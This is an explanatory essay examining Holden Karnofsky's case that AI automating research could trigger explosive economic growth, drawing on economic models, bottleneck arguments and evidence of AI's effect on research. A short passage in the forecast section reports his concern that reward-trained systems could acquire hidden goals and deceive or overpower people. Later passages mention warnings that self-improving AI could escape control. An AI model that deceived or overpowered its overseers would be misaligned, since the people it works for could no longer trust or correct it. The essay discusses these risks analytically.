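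Davidson gives several reasons for expecting an explosion anyway. One is that growth would rise for a while as AI took over research, even if it later fell back. The reason Davidson finds most convincing is that working out how to automate a task is itself research, so AI researchers could develop the robots and software that take over goods production.

This is a good reply, but it changes the argument, because research AI would then produce explosive growth by first automating much of the rest of the economy, including physical work. A system could meet Karnofsky's definition of PASTA years before there were enough robots to do that.

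Davidson also points out that β may be much lower in the fields that matter most for building AI. Estimates he cites imply a β of about 0.2 for computer hardware and 0.15 for machine-learning software. AI that improved its own chips and code might therefore multiply fast enough to outweigh the difficulty of research in other fields. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models this narrower feedback loop, which shortages of human labour, computing power or data can still break.

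If β is 0.5, which the recent patent evidence would allow, automating research would be enough by itself to make growth accelerate. A higher β makes Karnofsky's default forecast more pessimistic, but it also makes it harder for AI researchers alone to accelerate growth. He can still hold both that forecast and the view that AI could produce explosive growth, but at a β of 3, AI would have to do far more than research.

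### Stagnation, explosion or collapse

Karnofsky uses this argument to support a larger claim that the 21st century could be the most important in human history. In *This Can't Go On*, he argues that steady growth of a few percent a year feels normal only because it has lasted longer than anyone alive can remember. At 2% a year, the world economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size in 8,200 years. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's.

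He therefore expects that growth will eventually fade away, accelerate until it hits physical limits, or be ended by a catastrophe. The January 2022 essay is about how to keep growth from fading away.

The calculation gives good reason to think that present growth is temporary, but it provides little evidence about this century. Growth could continue at 2% for another thousand years and still stop long before the economy ran out of atoms. Karnofsky's case that the change could come soon depends on the AI argument, with some support from history.

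The historical support comes largely from David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), published by Open Philanthropy. Roodman found that the world economy has tended to grow faster as it got larger. According to the figures Davidson quotes, annual growth first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. A curve fitted to the whole record reaches infinity in 2047.

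That date shouldn't be taken literally. The curve already fits badly, since it implies faster growth than the world has seen since 1960. Davidson attributes the poor fit to the demographic transition. The model assumes that more output leads to more people, so he would trust it again only if AI could take the place of those people.

A more basic problem is that estimates of ancient output are very poor. Many economists think growth jumped once, around the Industrial Revolution, instead of accelerating for millennia. Davidson's best evidence for the loop comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that were cut off from one another about 10,000 years ago. Regions that started with more people had more advanced technology by 1500. But five regions is a very small sample, and Davidson notes that Eurasia may also have had better plants and animals to domesticate.

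Karnofsky concedes much of this in his note on the historical record. He calls the data a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with accelerating growth and says he is far from confident about it. The main alternative is that history consists of distinct phases, each with its own growth rate. He replies that another, faster phase could still begin, and cites the economist Robin Hanson, who extrapolated from past phases to an economy that doubles every two weeks or less. Karnofsky admits there is no strong reason to expect the phases to follow a pattern. He thinks that losing the historical evidence would weaken his case but leave the theoretical argument intact, which seems right.

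Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year and tentatively puts the chance of it by 2100 at about 30%. He gives a 45% chance that by 2080 AI will be able to do any job a person can do remotely. Allowing for mistakes in the models and unforeseen bottlenecks, he gives a 60% chance that this would lead to explosive growth. Multiplying the two gives 27%, and a small allowance for other causes brings it close to 30%. He says that on another day he might have answered 15% or 60%.

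Economists in a survey he cites were far more sceptical. All of them saw at least a 90% chance that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100, although they were not asked to consider advanced AI. Davidson thinks the most likely outcome, at about 40%, is that growth slows, which Karnofsky says in his January essay will happen by default.

Karnofsky estimates a two-thirds chance that AI powerful enough to transform the world will arrive by 2100, and about a 50% chance that it will arrive by 2060. He doesn't assume that this would be good. Developers would probably create PASTA by trial and error, rewarding results without knowing what aims the system had picked up. If gaining control of more electricity often led to rewards, the system might come to want electricity for its own sake, and its developers might not notice until it was very capable. Karnofsky worries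 that such systems could deceive or overpower people, and that people could use them to develop devastating weapons.

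## What could hold growth back, and what has AI done to research so far?

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 of those days' work instantly. The project still takes ten days, so research runs ten times faster. The remaining steps are a bottleneck, and better AI can't speed up the project further until it takes over some of them. If AI needed nine days for its part, the project would take 19 days and research would run only about five times faster.

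A tenfold speed-up would transform science, but it would happen only once. In the research equation with β = 3, ten times the research effort eventually multiplies the stock of ideas by about 2.2, and growth then returns to its old rate. For growth to keep accelerating, AI has to keep taking over the remaining research steps. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers can do almost immediately, though a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

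By the same arithmetic, the speed-up depends heavily on what "essentially all" means in Karnofsky's definition of PASTA. Automating 90% of the time that research now takes would make it ten times faster, and automating 99% would make it a hundred times faster. One reader of his essays complained that the definition leaves the size of the speed-up open. The reader added that scientists of earlier centuries might think machines had already taken over most of their work, yet no explosion followed. Karnofsky replied that enough automation would make science advance dramatically faster than it ever has, though he accepted that this was neither self-evident nor tightly proven.

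### An economy of weak links

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's remark that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet American growth stayed at about 2% a year. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the whole economy to explain why and to project the effects of AI.

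In their model, output depends on many tasks, and either people or machines do each one. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and even an infinite amount of one task leaves total output finite. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed, output would rise by this factor:

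(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of GDP, so making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the work people can do at a computer makes up a third of GDP. If AI made all of that work infinitely productive, GDP would rise by less than a fifth.

These small numbers depend heavily on σ. With σ at 0.5, automating all that computer work would raise output by half, and with σ at 0.75 it would more than triple it. The calculation also treats the displaced workers as idle. If they could all move to the remaining tasks and be equally productive there, the gain at a σ of 0.3 would be nearly 80%. Some would lack the skills for those tasks, so the true figure would probably lie in between.

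The full model lets automation spread over time. Jones and Tonetti find that since 1950 machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most past growth came from moving work from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity in American private business up to 2023 would not have happened.

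In both projections of future growth, ideas improve the machines and the machines help produce ideas, with β set to 3. One assumes that machines keep improving as they have in private business as a whole, and the other that machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry.

| | As in private business | As in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
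| Yearly fall in the share of tasks left to people, at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth in income per person | 2.5% a year by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person around 2060 | 13% above the old trend | infinite, unless some tasks always need people |

The second projection is an extreme case. It starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate.

In the first projection, weak links only just "tame the growth explosion", as the paper's subtitle puts it. Jones and Tonetti's approximate formula implies that growth explodes if the share of tasks left to people falls by more than about 1.75% a year, and their historical figure is 1.7%. Even below the threshold, growth in their central case drifts towards 19% a year, though so slowly that hardly anyone now alive would notice. The finding that the acceleration takes decades is more robust. The first projection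 looks the same for 75 years whether or not some tasks remain human forever.

Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that their historical data are shaky. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum advantage of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

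*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) had already responded to objections of this kind by arguing that an economy in which some tasks are always done by people could still make enormous temporary gains. Jones and Tonetti's formula partly supports this. Infinite productivity in 95% of tasks multiplies output by about 3.6 if σ is 0.3, and by 20 if σ is 0.5. The smaller gain equals about five years of growth at 30% a year, and growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to how seriously each side takes weak links.

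### Experiments, computing power and adoption

Some of the remaining steps are slow for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, no matter how quickly AI designs it. Laboratories can run more trials at once, but later experiments often depend on the results of earlier ones. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* applies this point to AI research, where more AI researchers may not be able to divide up work that has to happen in sequence.

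Ord (2026) analyzes such delays mathematically in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He defines the generation time as the time one AI system takes to help produce its successor. If that time has a minimum, such as a month to train a model, capabilities can't become infinite in finite time, no matter how much each generation improves on the last. Progress could still be faster than exponential.

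AI research also needs computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. If experiments are what limits progress, a million more AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. Attempts to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips have so far been inconclusive.

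People then have to use the research results. Firms need time to reorganise, and regulators and voters can block changes. Local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such delays could last a long time, but they are a weaker objection to Karnofsky's claim about what AI could do than to any particular date for when it will happen.

### When AI improves AI

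AI research has one property that research on corn or cancer lacks, which is that its output can do more of the same research. Suppose AI does all the work of improving AI software. The number of AI researchers is then the available computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software, A. If computing power is fixed, the research equation becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

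Growth accelerates if β is below λ, so if λ is 1, β has to be below 1. With β at its economy-wide value of 3, growth would slow toward zero.

But β is probably much lower for AI software, which improves very quickly, as chips do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of given ability falls by two thirds every year, which means efficiency triples. Research inputs have also roughly tripled each year. If the two grow at the same rate, β equals λ, or 1 if there is no duplication. That is a third of the economy-wide figure, though well above the 0.15 that Davidson cited in 2021, and almost exactly the value at which progress turns from slowing down to speeding up. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* reaches a more optimistic conclusion about the loop, that AI software likely improves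 faster than research effort grows.

Doubling A in AI software is not the same amount of progress as doubling total factor productivity, so one can't simply use the lower β for the whole economy. But it does double the number of AI researchers the same chips can run, which is what this loop requires.

People still do much of the work, so *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* derives a condition that doesn't assume full automation. AI progress sustains its own acceleration, with no growth in computing power or human researchers, if:

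return to research × extra research effort per unit of AI capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

The growth rates above make the first term 1. The third term is about 6.5 if one measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that puts results from many AI tests on one scale. One extra point on the index therefore has to raise research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

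Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold, and the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. However, the average may understate the recent gain per point, which appears to be growing.

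*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also models the rest of the economy. In the model, progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two feedback loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, income becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors.

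This result is startling given how little automation it requires outside software, but it assumes that all software research has been automated, which is the hardest part and hasn't happened yet. It does show how AI might get around the high economy-wide β, because fast-improving fields can speed up progress in others. Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration on its own, with about 50% for better software, 65% for better chip technology, and 80% for building more chips.

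Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti's second projection implies the same, so the two groups agree on more of the mathematics than a reader would expect from their titles. They disagree mainly about how fast the human share of the work will shrink.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, tries to measure this for AI research. He separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it gets out of each chip. An explosion needs both to improve quickly. If AI only became more efficient, the tasks left to humans would hold research back, and if it only learned new tasks, a fixed stock of chips would have to cover ever more work. AI never does every task in his model, but acceleration can continue if the human share shrinks fast enough. In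 the paper's opening example, the automated share rises from 90% to 99% to 99.9%.

Each kind of progress passes Tadepalli's test if its return exceeds 1. He estimates a return of 3.45 for learning new tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, but the plausible range for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations. It never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurs in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, so 49% seems somewhat too high.

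### Discoveries

AI's contribution to discovery is easiest to see where computers can check the answer. In 2022, researchers used AI to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, an example Ord mentions. More recently, AI agents have improved on the best known solutions to some optimisation problems, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

This is what one would expect from Karnofsky's argument, at least in fields where nobody has to wait for a physical experiment. It is much weaker evidence about medicine or engineering. New results also don't show that β is low, because they may have taken far more research effort than earlier ones.

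The evidence from the natural sciences is more mixed. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reviews a study of papers published between 1980 and 2025. It found that natural scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. The gap in output may exist because more productive scientists adopted AI sooner, and the number of papers is a poor measure of ideas. In drug discovery, AI helped most with moderately novel drugs and in firms with enough expertise to weed out false positives.

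AI can also widen the range of topics scientists study. After the release of AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, basic research increased on proteins whose structures were previously unknown. Whether AI leads scientists to crowded topics or neglected ones seems to depend on the tool.

### The speed of AI research

At AI companies, the amount of code has grown faster than any measure of finished research. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of the coding tool Claude Code. The number of lines of code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

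Estimates of the resulting productivity gains are lower. In a 2026 survey by the evaluation organisation METR, technical workers put their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times, compared with the fourfold estimate at Anthropic. Neither figure measures how much faster AI itself is improving, because coding is only part of research. If coding were a third of the work and became four times as fast while nothing else changed, research would speed up by only a third overall.

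Choosing what to work on could also be a bottleneck. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, against 50% for Claude models from 2025. The developers' own reports on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, summarised in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that the models generally beat people who had between 8 and 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but often failed at complex debugging. Trehan and Chopra, in *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in both the models' judgement about what to pursue and their execution.

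Anthropic nevertheless expects AI progress to speed up, its co-founder Jack Clark said in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Clark has estimated a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full self-improvement could also make it easier to lose control of AI.

Anthropic also employs Karnofsky, and it sells the AI whose effects are in question. He discussed his job there, and whether anyone can trust an AI company, in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, host Spencer Greenberg asked him about the themes of the 2022 essay, including why output per researcher falls as a field matures and whether many AI systems working together could speed up research. His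 financial interest calls for more caution about what he says now than about the essays, which he wrote while at Open Philanthropy.

### Economic growth

The wider economy shows little sign of explosive growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu forecast that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, while Aghion and Bunel forecast 0.7.

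These numbers show that AI can become useful in research long before most firms notice any benefit. They don't refute Karnofsky, whose argument concerns AI that can do nearly all research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* allows that a similar gap could last, with AI rapidly getting better at improving algorithms and at other work that is easy to check, while its broader usefulness grows slowly. The strong results on optimisation problems and the weaker ones in autonomous research fit that pattern.

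The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how quickly people, organisations and institutions change than on what the models can do. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products and getting people to adopt them, which is slower, and they expect the economic transformation to take decades. On this view, a rapid acceleration in AI research would not necessarily change the rest of the economy quickly. The survey of executives fits their view for now, though AI that became good at open-ended work could take over some of the organisational work too.

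If they are right, Karnofsky would need to revise his ranking of more researchers above better institutions, because once AI makes researchers plentiful, institutions that can test, approve and use their ideas would become the scarcer input.
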